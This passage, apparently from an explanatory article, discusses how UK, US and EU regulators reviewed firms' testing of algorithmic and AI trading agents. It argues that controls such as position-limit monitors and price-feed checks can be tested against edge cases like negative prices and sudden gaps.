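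The FCA based its findings on firms' documents, a data request and meetings. It didn't report running any tests itself or say how many faults the firms' tests had caught, so the review is better evidence about firms' procedures than about whether the agents stay within their risk limits.

FINRA found similar gaps in the US. Some brokers had not documented details of their annual review, such as which systems and thresholds they had examined. Others excluded certain order types from their price controls, which a test using only ordinary orders would not reveal.

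When ESMA published its briefing in February 2026, it noted that national supervisors in the EU had diverged in their practices on testing, among other areas. In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA asks firms to assess their compliance with RTS 6 article by article. It also asks supervisors to check how these assessments deal with AI, which RTS 6 does not mention.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

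A sceptic can object that no test protects against edge cases, since they are by definition untested. Adding the last crisis to the test data prepares an agent for that crisis, but the next one may be different.

This objection applies much less to tests of the policy's controls than to tests of its judgment. Before April 2020, a tester at Interactive Brokers could have entered an oil price of −$1 without having any opinion about the oil market. The test would have shown that the price feed rejected the negative price and that customers could not close their positions. Testers can also try a price of zero, a missing price or a 50% drop within a second.

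Testers can also check how a system responds to a breach without knowing what would cause it. For example, a tester can make the broker's record show 2,001 shares when the limit is 2,000, then check whether the monitor blocks new purchases. In live trading, the cause might be a lost fill, a duplicate order, an assigned option or something nobody has listed. The block should work in every case, as long as the monitor reads the broker's record. Article 14 of RTS 6 already requires firms to plan for outages and for lost or altered data, and to test those plans every year.

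Testing an agent's controls can't remove the risk of a price gap. In January 2015, an agent holding euros might have found no buyer near its stop price even if every control had passed. Tests can show how quickly the agent tries to sell, but the loss also depends on how much it holds when the price jumps.
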